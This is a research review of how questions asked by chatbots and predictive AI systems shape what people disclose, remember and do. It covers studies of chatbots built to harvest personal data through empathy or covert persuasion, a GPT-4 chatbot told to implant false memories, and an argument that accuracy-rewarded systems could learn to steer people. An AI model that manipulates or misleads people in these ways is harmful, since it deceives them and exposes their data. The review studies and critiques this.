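These findings might not apply to conversational models, which are more like interviewers than forms. Early evidence suggests that many people still treat them as machines. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people said they were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human one, but only six people in the second round and none in the first said they were more comfortable with the AI. In a field study of an AI diary, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants said they had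 shared things they would not normally tell other people, such as the death of a relative. Neither study checked whether people had told the truth.

Feeling less observed can also make people less careful. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be judging them. But the lack of social pressure made people feel they could put less effort into explaining themselves. When the AI asked several questions at once, they sometimes answered only the first.

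Blair and colleagues argue that a sensitive question distorts an answer only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have someone in mind while answering, believe that this person could learn the answer, think that this person would prefer a particular answer, and expect to suffer for not giving it. Replacing a human interviewer with a chatbot removes one person whose disapproval might matter, but the lender, employer or welfare agency will still read the answers. One user of the AI diary said of its contents, "I decide what to do with it", whereas a loan applicant doesn't decide what the lender does with their answers.

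### Open requests, help first, or empathy

How a chatbot asks for information may matter as much as the fact that it is a machine. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 502 people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. The researchers wanted to know how easily somebody could build a chatbot to collect personal data, so the chatbots had no legitimate use for the data. Participants could talk about anything they liked and learned the study's purpose only afterwards.

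One of the four versions was an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to collect anything. Another asked openly for personal information. A help-first version was supposed to answer the user's question before asking for information in return. An empathetic version also helped first, and it responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality. The researchers ran each version on three open models, for a total of 12 chatbots, and 40 to 45 people talked to each chatbot.

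A program then counted the personal facts in each conversation, including age, hobbies, health and income. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had given it false information.

| Chatbot | Personal information obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 verified fakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least, usually close to none | Lower | 7.5% (3 people) |
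| Open requests | Most | Higher | 40% (16 people) |
| Help first | Most, about the same as open requests | Higher | 42.5% (17 people) |
| Empathetic | More than ordinary, less than the other two | Lower | 10% (4 people) |

Offering help first made little difference, perhaps because the open version also gave help before making a request in more than half of its conversations. People found both versions' questions less relevant and less justified than those of the empathetic and ordinary chatbots, and some felt interrogated. One person seeking advice about changing jobs expected questions about skills but was asked for a name and age.

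To find the fakers in the last column, Zhan and colleagues took a random sample of 70 people who said they had given false information and compared their answers to the chatbot with the recruitment service's records. They could check 41 of these people, and 40 had given false details. The percentages therefore show how the known fakers were divided among the chatbots, not how many of each chatbot's users lied. The ordinary chatbot's low share is unsurprising, since it rarely asked for anything that people might want to fake.

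The empathetic chatbot is a better comparison because it asked for personal information about as often as the open and help-first versions. Four of the verified fakers had used it, compared with 16 for the open version and 17 for the help-first version. Its users also reported giving false information about as rarely as the ordinary chatbot's users. These self-reports are not fully reliable. Of the 20 people who said they had been truthful and whose answers the researchers could check, 3 had given details that did not match.

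Blunt questions alerted people to the risk, and some lied to protect themselves. Warm questions drew mostly truthful answers, but the people answering saw little more risk than in an ordinary chat, even though the chatbot was collecting their data. Lying was a sensible way for people who distrusted the blunt chatbots to use the little control they had. A developer who made a chatbot friendlier to prevent false answers would get better data by making people less cautious.

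The empathetic chatbot in the trial also kept to the subject better, and its users praised the relevance of its questions. Zhan and colleagues did not test a chatbot that asked relevant questions in a neutral tone, so it isn't clear whether sympathy or relevance made people more truthful. If relevance was the main reason, a medical model could get honest answers without pretending to be a friend, because questions about, say, a hormone treatment would be relevant to its predictions.

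The participants also had no stake in what the chatbot concluded about them. They lied to protect their privacy, whereas a loan applicant may lie to get the loan. A sympathetic tone might not discourage lies of that kind.

### A form and a conversation

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 additional people a form inviting them to provide details such as age, income and religion so that a chatbot could personalise its replies. Only 12 (24 percent) provided anything. Among people who talked to chatbots built on the largest model, 97.5 percent of those using the help-first version and 93 percent of those using the empathetic version disclosed personal information.

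This comparison exaggerates the effect of conversation. The 50 people were not part of the random assignment, and the two groups of chatbot users were the ones that had disclosed the most. The form told people that every answer was optional and gave them a button to continue without answering, while the chatbots did neither. A chatbot user also counted as having disclosed something after mentioning a single personal fact at any point in a long conversation.

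People were not especially honest on the form either. Four of the 12 who used it gave false details, including all three who filled in every field. Eight of the nine who left some fields blank gave accurate details. The sample is tiny, but a plausible explanation is that people who are willing to skip a question have less need to invent an answer. If larger studies confirmed the pattern, developers could expect to get fewer but more accurate answers by making questions easy to skip.

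### When people don't notice

In Zhan and colleagues' trial, many people could tell that the blunter chatbots were designed to get their data. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots designed to hide this purpose. Its 84 participants in China each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. In one part of the experiment, the chatbot secretly tried to learn a particular kind of fact, such as one about the person's health or finances. Some chatbots also used persuasion techniques, and one version chose its technique according to how willing and able to disclose the person seemed.

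The chatbots that used persuasion techniques obtained the kind of fact they sought in 61.7 percent of conversations, compared with 20.2 percent for a chatbot that hid its aim but didn't use them. The paper's comparison of individual techniques gives 32.7 percent for the chatbot without them, so persuasion may have less than tripled the rate. Participants did not detect the manipulation and rated the persuasive chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. Many assumed that the chatbot needed the information to give good advice.

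People said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but the researchers did not check it. The experiment therefore supports Zhan and colleagues' finding that people can disclose a lot without feeling at risk, but adds little evidence about whether they tell the truth. It also suggests that feeling comfortable with a question is weak evidence of an informed choice to answer it.

People may not think about privacy while they are working on a task. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computing students write emails, summarise documents and do similar tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for the personal details in the material. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a name, address or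 similar detail. The panel let them remove the detail, make it more general or replace it with a fake one.

With the panel, the students paid more attention to privacy and took more steps to protect it, sometimes by editing messages themselves. All ten used the panel in their second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The details were invented, although the researchers encouraged the students to treat them as real. Still, the study shows that a short notice at the right moment can make people think about what they send.

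The three kinds of protection affect a predictive model very differently. If a patient replaces an exact date of birth with the year, the model loses a little precision. If the patient removes the date, the model can at least treat it as missing. A fake date looks real, so it can make the prediction wrong without anyone noticing. Developers who want to protect both privacy and accuracy should therefore let people give vaguer answers, such as an age range. Some of Zhan and colleagues' participants did this unprompted, giving their age as "between the ages of 21-25" or saying only that they came from Europe.

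A model may still infer a fact that someone leaves out of the conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one language model play 240 people talking to a chatbot about their mental health. Each simulated person had a profile of 21 facts from a national health survey, including age, education, depression and use of medication. The researchers told the model to treat these facts as private and not to volunteer them. A second model then read each conversation and tried to work out the profile.

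The model could infer 33 to 41 percent of the facts in a profile, and its first guess about those facts was right 76.5 percent of the time. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. The simulated people disclosed about as much overall as clients in real counselling transcripts, but real people may give different clues. If the result holds for real people, a right to skip a question protects them only when the system does not guess the answer.

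### Giving a reason and letting people skip

Explaining why a question is relevant seems likely to encourage honest answers, but Zhan and colleagues provide only indirect evidence that it does. The chatbots whose questions seemed least relevant and least justified got the most false answers. However, they differed from the empathetic chatbot in other ways too, and the researchers did not randomly vary whether a chatbot gave a reason. An explanation would also have helped the job seeker who could not see why the chatbot wanted a name and age.

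A reason can also mislead people. The participants in *Power of Words* came up with their own reason for the questions, which was wrong. A system could just as easily state a false reason, and most people couldn't check it. Joren and colleagues' systems show the measured gain in accuracy before each question. That figure is harder to fake, at least if someone outside the company can audit it.

Letting people skip questions may reduce lying, as the nine partly completed forms suggest, but only if people believe that skipping is safe. That is doubtful when the decision-maker can draw conclusions from a skipped question. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning applicants to a form with or without a skip button, and with or without a promise that skipping won't count against them, then comparing their answers with records. None of the experiments described here did this.

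### Honesty pledges

A cheaper remedy is to ask people to promise to tell the truth. One version became popular with governments after a 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The paper described two small laboratory experiments and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had to report how far they had driven.

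Five of the original researchers later joined two others to test the idea again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with a total of 5,794 people. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of them, including a close repeat of one of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. The researchers also noticed that, in the insurance data, customers who would sign at the top had driven an average of 59,693 miles before the experiment and the others 75,035, a difference that random assignment should not produce in such a large group. The journal eventually retracted the 2012 paper over concerns about fabricated data, as Retraction Watch reports in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

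Kristal and colleagues stress that their conclusion concerns only where people sign. One of their six studies included people who signed nothing, and signing at the bottom made no difference compared with not signing, but they consider this too little evidence to say whether a signed declaration is better than none. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) compared pledges with no pledge on a much larger scale in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. In their study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Each player saw one of 21 pledges or none.

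Ten of the 21 pledges significantly increased honesty, raising tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which pledge would work best. A developer who adds a pledge to a chatbot should therefore test its exact wording.

Even with the most effective pledge, more than half of the evasion remained, and the game was played for small sums. Someone who needs a loan to keep their home has a much stronger motive to lie. A pledge also can't prevent errors of memory or self-deception, because people who believe their own false answers can sincerely promise that they are true.

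### Hiding individual answers, or checking them

Survey researchers have also tried to make it safe to answer honestly by hiding each person's true answer. In one form of randomised response, people secretly toss a coin. If it lands heads they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails they say yes whatever the truth. Suppose that 20 percent of people have evaded tax. If everyone follows the instructions, the half who got tails and a fifth of the others will say yes, which makes 60 percent in total. The researchers can work back from the 60 percent to the 20 percent, but they can't tell who said yes because of the coin.

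This protection makes the method unsuitable for most predictions about individuals. In the example, only one in three people who say yes has evaded tax. The coin is meant to prevent anyone, including a lender, from identifying individual evaders from their answers.

The method doesn't reliably make people more honest either. Höglinger and Jann had 6,152 people play one of two online dice games for a $2 bonus and then asked whether they had reported the result honestly. Some answered a direct question, and others used one of three indirect methods. None of the three classified people more accurately overall than the direct question. More cheaters confessed under one of them, but it also wrongly identified about 11 percent of the honest players as cheaters, probably because the instructions confused them.

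The difference between the two games mattered more. In one, players predicted a die roll without telling anybody, so nobody could check whether they were right. About 25 percent cheated, which the researchers could calculate because honest players would win one time in six. In the other game, players had to roll a six on a digital die, and they could easily guess that the computer had recorded the roll. Only about 5 percent cheated.

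When asked directly, about 70 percent of the players who had cheated in the game with the recorded die admitted it, compared with about 10 percent in the other game. The recorded die would have put off more cautious people, so the cheaters in the two games probably differed, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one between the rates of cheating. But both comparisons suggest that people are more honest when the truth can be checked, even if, like these players, they haven't been told that anybody will check.

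When the stakes are high, the possibility of a check therefore seems to be the strongest of these remedies. A lender might get more honest answers by asking only for facts it could verify and examining documents from a random sample of applicants. Most applicants then wouldn't have to find documents. However, the dice games don't show how rare the checks could become before people started to lie again.

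Checks cannot verify facts that leave no record, such as suicidal thoughts. They are also harder on honest people who lack documents, such as the family in the child-protection example if it could not afford a psychiatrist to make the diagnosis. Documents also often reveal more than the answer to the question. A full medical record would confirm that the man in the emergency room takes testosterone, but it would also disclose everything else in it. Peppet's example of a lender that queries an employer's computer suggests a narrower kind of proof, in which the record holder discloses only a single fact.

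## Experiments on questions that change the answer or the person

Checking documents can expose a lie, but it may not help when a question has altered what an honest person remembers. A question can also change what people do next, which may be what the model is meant to predict. Asking is therefore an intervention as well as a measurement. Most methods for choosing questions don't account for this, and assume that the answer already exists and stays the same however the system asks for it.

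### Leading questions and false memories

In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. According to *Visual memory*, people estimated 32 miles per hour on average when the question said the cars "contacted" each other, and 41 when it said "smashed". Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea* that a week later, people who had heard "smashed" were also more likely than people who had heard "hit" to remember broken glass, though there was none in the film.

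Later experiments found that people accept false details more readily when the event is further in the past and when they hear the details several times. A patient who has to answer repeated questions about a chemical exposure 20 years ago is vulnerable for both reasons.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot asks leading questions. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. The control group went straight to a memory test. The second group first filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which took a false detail for granted. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a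 chatbot that asked them and did nothing else.

The fourth group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4 that also commented on their answers. The researchers told it to confirm answers that accepted a false detail and to cast doubt on answers that didn't. One person said they weren't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match "the records we have", and the person later reported having seen a tattoo that didn't exist.

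The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted, on average, on the memory test that day and again a week later.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also commented | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the day of the experiment, the chatbot that only asked questions did not produce significantly more false memories than the form, so the comments probably had more effect than the chat format. The effect of the comments lasted, but the gap between the fourth group and the control group shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, because the control group's false memories nearly doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people lose track of where a detail came from. The first memory test had mentioned false details such as the tattoo, so a test meant only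 to measure memory may have created some false memories.

The researchers told this chatbot to mislead people, so the experiment shows what a bad interviewer can do, not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead someone. There appears to be no direct replication with a newer model. *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, describes a related experiment that some of the same researchers ran with 180 people. It found that chatbots also created more false memories when they subtly introduced false information into a conversation.

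A predictive system could ask leading questions without being told to. It often chooses a question because it has already predicted a likely answer, and the wording may reveal that answer. For example, it might ask "When did you start taking testosterone?" instead of "Do you take any hormones?" A patient who can't remember what was in an old prescription might then accept that it was testosterone.

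Summaries carry a similar risk. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 330 people watched an animated road accident and read a summary of it a day or two later. Those who read an accurate summary remembered key details correctly 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for those who read an inaccurate one. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no difference. The accurate summary may have refreshed people's memories, so the gap is probably larger than the harm done by the inaccurate one. But the result still raises a doubt about asking patients to correct a chatbot's summary, as AMIE does, because they may adopt a mistake instead of noticing it.

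Explicit warnings work better than labels. Loftus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warning people after they encountered misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half, although results varied greatly between studies. Warnings about a particular detail were much more effective than general ones, but a system can give a specific warning only if it can identify the doubtful detail.

### Questions that help people remember

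Early questions can also protect a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third answered brief, straightforward questions from a chatbot, a third answered similar questions from a person, and the rest answered none. A week later, everyone had a detailed interview in person. The chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, the group questioned by a person recalled 52.5, and the group asked no early questions recalled 38.2. The early questions did not significantly increase the number of errors.

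The chatbot in this experiment followed a police protocol and collected answers without evaluating them. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, found some further evidence that a protocol helps. They had 28 people watch a video of a robbery and write a witness statement with either ordinary GPT or a version instructed to follow a standard witness-interview protocol. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event was a better guide to how much they recalled. Some users of the ordinary version asked it to supply details they might have missed, which can easily give people false memories. Everyone in the study used GPT, so the results can't show whether either version improved recall compared with writing alone.

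*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidelines for interviewing children. Interviewers should rely mainly on open requests such as "Tell me what happened", which produce the longest and most accurate accounts. Yes-or-no questions encourage guessing and agreement, and suggestive questions carry the highest risk of false answers.

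In one experiment, 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and then answered questions from either ChatGPT, read aloud by a researcher, or an untrained person. Children gave more correct information in response to recommended questions, whether these came from ChatGPT or a person. ChatGPT and the untrained people asked similar proportions of recommended questions. Children gave less false information overall when ChatGPT interviewed them, but only because it asked fewer questions. The amount of false information per question was about the same.

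This advice conflicts with most methods of active feature acquisition, which choose among narrow questions because the expected information gain of a yes-or-no answer is easy to calculate. The conflict may matter less for adults, who are less suggestible than young children. A system could still begin with an open request and ask narrow questions only about what the person leaves out. It would then have to interpret the open answer correctly, which language models don't always do when patients use their own words.

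### When a question changes behaviour

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) cite this example in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 published tests.

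The average effect was much smaller than in the example, at 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If half of a group would otherwise have acted, 0.24 corresponds to about ten more people acting in every 100, and 0.15 to six or seven. The effect was larger for students and for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable.

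The evidence on health is weaker still. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials covering about 104,000 people. On average, asking questions changed behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations, or two to three people in every 100 on the same assumption. The researchers found signs of publication bias here too. The effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials with plans registered in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37.

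The six preregistered trials deserve more weight than their number suggests, because registration in advance makes it harder to report only the outcomes that worked and because these trials included more than half of all the participants. But results varied considerably even among them, and a question that has no effect on bowel screening might still affect an easier behaviour, such as flossing. Overall, a single question usually seems to change health behaviour very little, if at all.

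Nobody has a well-supported explanation of the effect. Answering may bring people's attitudes to mind, remind them uncomfortably of past failures, or make the action easier to imagine, but Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations in their data. They do mention studies in which asking about a behaviour made people with a negative attitude to it less likely to do it, as we would expect if answering brings attitudes to mind.

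For most predictions, an influence this small matters less than the information in the answer, but it can go unnoticed. Van den Berg and colleagues asked everyone in their study of newly unemployed people in Germany to estimate their own chances of finding a job, so the results can't show whether making the estimate affected how hard anyone looked for work.

### Asking about suicidal thoughts

A more serious worry is that a model that asks about suicidal thoughts might encourage them, and so help to cause the outcome it was meant to predict. However, *Depression in patients with spondyloarthritis*, a review about people with a group of inflammatory joint diseases, tells clinicians that asking about suicide does not increase the risk.

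The review mentions this only in passing and did not test it. Its advice is also for clinicians, who can respond when a patient says yes. A chatbot that asks someone at home about suicide and then moves on to its next question might have a different effect. Nock and colleagues' study of emergency patients can't show how asking affects people, because it had no comparison group of patients who weren't asked about suicidal thoughts.

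The wording of a question can affect the answer even if asking is safe. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that doctors' phrasing biases patients' replies. For example, "You're not thinking of harming yourself, are you?" makes it easier to say no than yes. A model that used this wording would miss some suicidal patients.

### Learning the truth or steering the person

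So far, the influence of a question has been an accident or the result of an instruction. A system could also learn to influence people because doing so is rewarded. The relevant theory is about performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), these are common when predictions concern people. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that a system can then be accurate either by learning about the world as it is or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

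Suppose a clinic wants to predict which of 100 similar patients will keep an appointment, 50 of whom would come if nobody asked them anything. The clinic's system can ask one of two questions. The first is "Do you have a way of getting here?" Half the patients say yes, and 40 of those 50 come. Of the 50 who say no, 10 come. The second question is "We can count on you to come, can't we?" Everyone says yes, and feeling committed makes 30 more people come.

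| Question | Patients who come | Predicted chance of coming | Correct yes-or-no forecasts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50% for everyone | 50 | 0.25 |
| "Do you have a way of getting here?" | 50 | 80% after a yes, 20% after a no | 80 | 0.16 |
| "We can count on you to come, can't we?" | 80 | 80% for everyone | 80 | 0.16 |

A system rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either question. The first reveals who has transport. The second reveals nothing, since everyone gives the same answer, but it makes the patients more alike. *Performative Prediction* separates the two effects with a formula. Let *θ* be the new system, *D*(*θ*) the people as they behave once it is in use, and *D*(*φ*) the people as they behave under the current system, which here asks nothing:

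Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

Risk is the average error. The first term on the right measures how well the system predicts people it has not influenced, and the bracketed part is how much its influence changes that error. For the question about transport, the sum is 0.16 = 0.16 + 0. For the other question, it is 0.16 = 0.34 − 0.18, so all of that question's apparent success comes from steering people. The 0.34 is the error from predicting an 80 percent chance for everyone when only half of them come, which is worse than the 0.25 from asking nothing.

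The clinic might be pleased, because it wants patients to come. But a question that discouraged all but 20 of them from coming would also score 0.16. Scoring the system on accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor raising attendance over lowering it.

An effect of 30 percentage points is far larger than the meta-analyses give reason to expect from a single question. Raising attendance from 50 to 52.5 percent would reduce the squared error by only 0.0006. The same 2.5-point increase would reduce it by about 0.016, or 25 times as much, if the patients already had an 80 percent chance of coming. Lowering a 20 percent chance to 17.5 percent would reduce it by the same amount. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore gains most by pushing people further in the direction they are already likely to go. That could be particularly harmful to people with poor prospects, such as jobseekers who are predicted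 to stay unemployed.

A system might also steer what people report instead of what happens to them. Breda and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing diagnoses with those that users later reported. If developers rewarded a symptom chatbot on this measure, it could score higher by convincing users that its diagnosis was right. The false-memory experiments suggest that confident feedback can sometimes convince people in this way.

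These are arguments about incentives, not evidence that a system has responded to them. Chan and colleagues' chatbot influenced people because of its instructions, not because a reward for accuracy had taught it to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports a shortage of standard benchmarks and realistic datasets. This work therefore shows that steering can be rewarded, but not how easily a trained model would learn to do it.

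### Removing the incentive

Developers can remove this incentive by training the system on stored records. Revealing a stored answer doesn't change the outcome in that record, so the system can't earn a reward by influencing anyone. Its questions may still affect people once it is in use, but it hasn't learned to choose them for that effect. The incentive returns if developers keep training the system on live conversations and the outcomes that follow. A language model that writes its own questions then has many more ways to steer people than a system limited to a human-reviewed list.

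Another approach is to change how a system is scored. Forecasters are often scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best average score for stating what they believe. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan (2022) shows that such a rule can reward manipulation when the forecast affects the outcome. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up. Chan constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this problem and also considers auditing forecasters and penalizing those who fail.

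In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) define an honest forecast as one that the forecaster still believes after announcing it. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the forecast with the best expected score arbitrarily close to an honest one if forecasts have limited influence on the outcome. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

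These rules apply to the forecast, not to the question that comes before it. In the clinic example, the system that asks "We can count on you to come, can't we?" makes an honest forecast, because it predicts that 80 percent of the patients will come and 80 percent do. A rule that guaranteed honest forecasts would not reduce the system's incentive to steer patients through its questions.

### Detecting an influence

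Developers can test for steering by leaving a question out for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's outcomes with those of people who were asked. In the clinic example, the question about transport would leave attendance unchanged, but the other question would raise it from 50 to 80 percent. With about 40 patients in each group, the clinic would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. To have the same chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 52.5 percent, it would need about 6,300 in each.

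Comparing averages would miss the effect of a question that made reliable patients more likely to attend and unreliable ones less likely. Developers should therefore group patients by whether the model rated them likely to attend before the question, and compare outcomes within each group. People who aren't asked the question may get a less accurate prediction, so the test is easier to justify for missed appointments than for heart attacks.

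Randomly varying a question's wording can reveal whether it is leading. If more patients report taking hormones when asked "When did you start taking hormones?" than when asked "Do you take any hormones?", at least one wording is distorting the answers. Checking prescriptions for a sample of the patients could show which.

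## Systems in use and the laws on what they may ask

Employers and courts have to settle on questions for everybody, whereas an experimenter can leave a question out for some people and see what changes. The people answering an employer or a court also have a job or their freedom at stake. AI job interviewers ask applicants about a long list of topics. A widely used American tool for predicting what defendants will do before trial works without asking them any questions. ChatGPT estimates its users' ages from their behaviour and asks for proof only when someone disputes the estimate.

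### Job interviews by AI

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report the results.

A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes and could cover 14 topics, including where applicants lived, which shifts they could work, and their career goals, experience and education. Recruiters could follow up on matters such as gaps in employment, and the AI used the same guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's test of language and reasoning.

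| Share of all applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed a month later | 5.42% | 4.62% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job after a month. About 82 percent of those who started lasted the month in both groups, so the increase in people still there after a month comes entirely from more people starting.

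Jabarian and Henkel think the AI obtained more useful information. It covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters. This was partly because recruiters much more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement, which saves time and loses little information. Recruiters scored both their own interviews and the AI's, and they gave higher scores to the applicants the AI had interviewed. They may have been more lenient with those applicants, but leniency alone should have led to weaker hires, and people hired after an AI interview were more likely to start once they had accepted an offer (73 percent, against 69 percent). In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of those hired did not fall. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid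 advisory post there after the study ended.

Five percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent failed for technical reasons. Applicants had to complete the interview and then take a test before they could get a job offer, so those who refused risked losing the chance of one.

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. The procedure may have raised that figure a little, because anyone who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human, so employers can learn something about applicants from the choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model of this by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the same experiment. If employers ignore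 the choice, applicants benefit from having it. If employers take it into account, weaker applicants end up worse off than if their interviewer had been assigned at random, even when they know how employers will interpret their choice. This resembles the unravelling of voluntary disclosure.

Other experiments are less reassuring about the downsides of AI interviews for applicants. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. The platform's AI interviews applicants for technical jobs for 30 to 40 minutes. It asks about each skill the job needs, with follow-up questions and a short coding task, and then rates the applicant on each skill.

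In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied and 1,108 completed the interview. Some recruiters saw only these applicants' CVs and an automatic match score, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. The pass rate was 46 percent for applicants chosen with the report and 29 percent for those chosen without it. In the second experiment, a live hiring process with 34,493 applications, the difference was similar, at 20 percentage points. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, and passing another interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well.

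The interview worked partly as a check on misreporting, because applicants need some knowledge of a skill to answer questions about it but can list it on a form without any. In the second experiment, about a fifth of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert assessed 60 of the recordings and agreed with the AI on 96 percent of these judgements.

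Three quarters of the people invited never completed the interview. CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16 percent of those who had dropped out reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 percent of those who had completed the interview and failed it. Aka and colleagues conclude that finishing mostly reflects how hard someone is looking for work. That is useful to an employer, but somebody with two jobs or small children may also drop out because it is hard to spare 40 minutes for an application that will probably fail.

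The applicants who drop out may also be the ones an employer wants. Aka and colleagues describe a field experiment from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a one-way recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the share who continued their application by about 53 percent, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. In the Philippine experiment, the AI talked with applicants and people judged them, which may be why so few refused.

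### Predicting without asking the defendant

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. Many courts use a score that predicts whether the defendant will return to court, and some of these scores rely on an interview. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, for instance, scores defendants partly on whether they have a phone, whether they own or rent their home, and whether they have had alcohol problems or mental health treatment.

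The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, has no interview. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes it as designed to be automated. It predicts missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence, and judges can depart from it, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which promotes the tool and supports courts that use it. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports that researchers built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and validated it on another 500,000. Its nine factors all come from administrative data: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, jail or prison sentences and missed court dates.

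The foundation said it dropped the interview mainly because interviewing everyone who is arrested takes a lot of staff time and the answers did not seem to help. Its researchers studied records from Kentucky, which had previously used an interview, and reported in 2013 that adding interview answers did not improve predictions once the model had the facts from the records.

By contrast, the answers of jobseekers in Germany and emergency patients in Boston added a good deal to their records. One likely reason for the difference is that those people had little to gain by lying to a researcher, whereas a defendant who admits to drug use may stay in jail. Another is that records of missed court dates come close to measuring the outcome itself. The Kentucky result also covers only the questions the state used to ask, so it doesn't rule out that some question could matter in a particular case.

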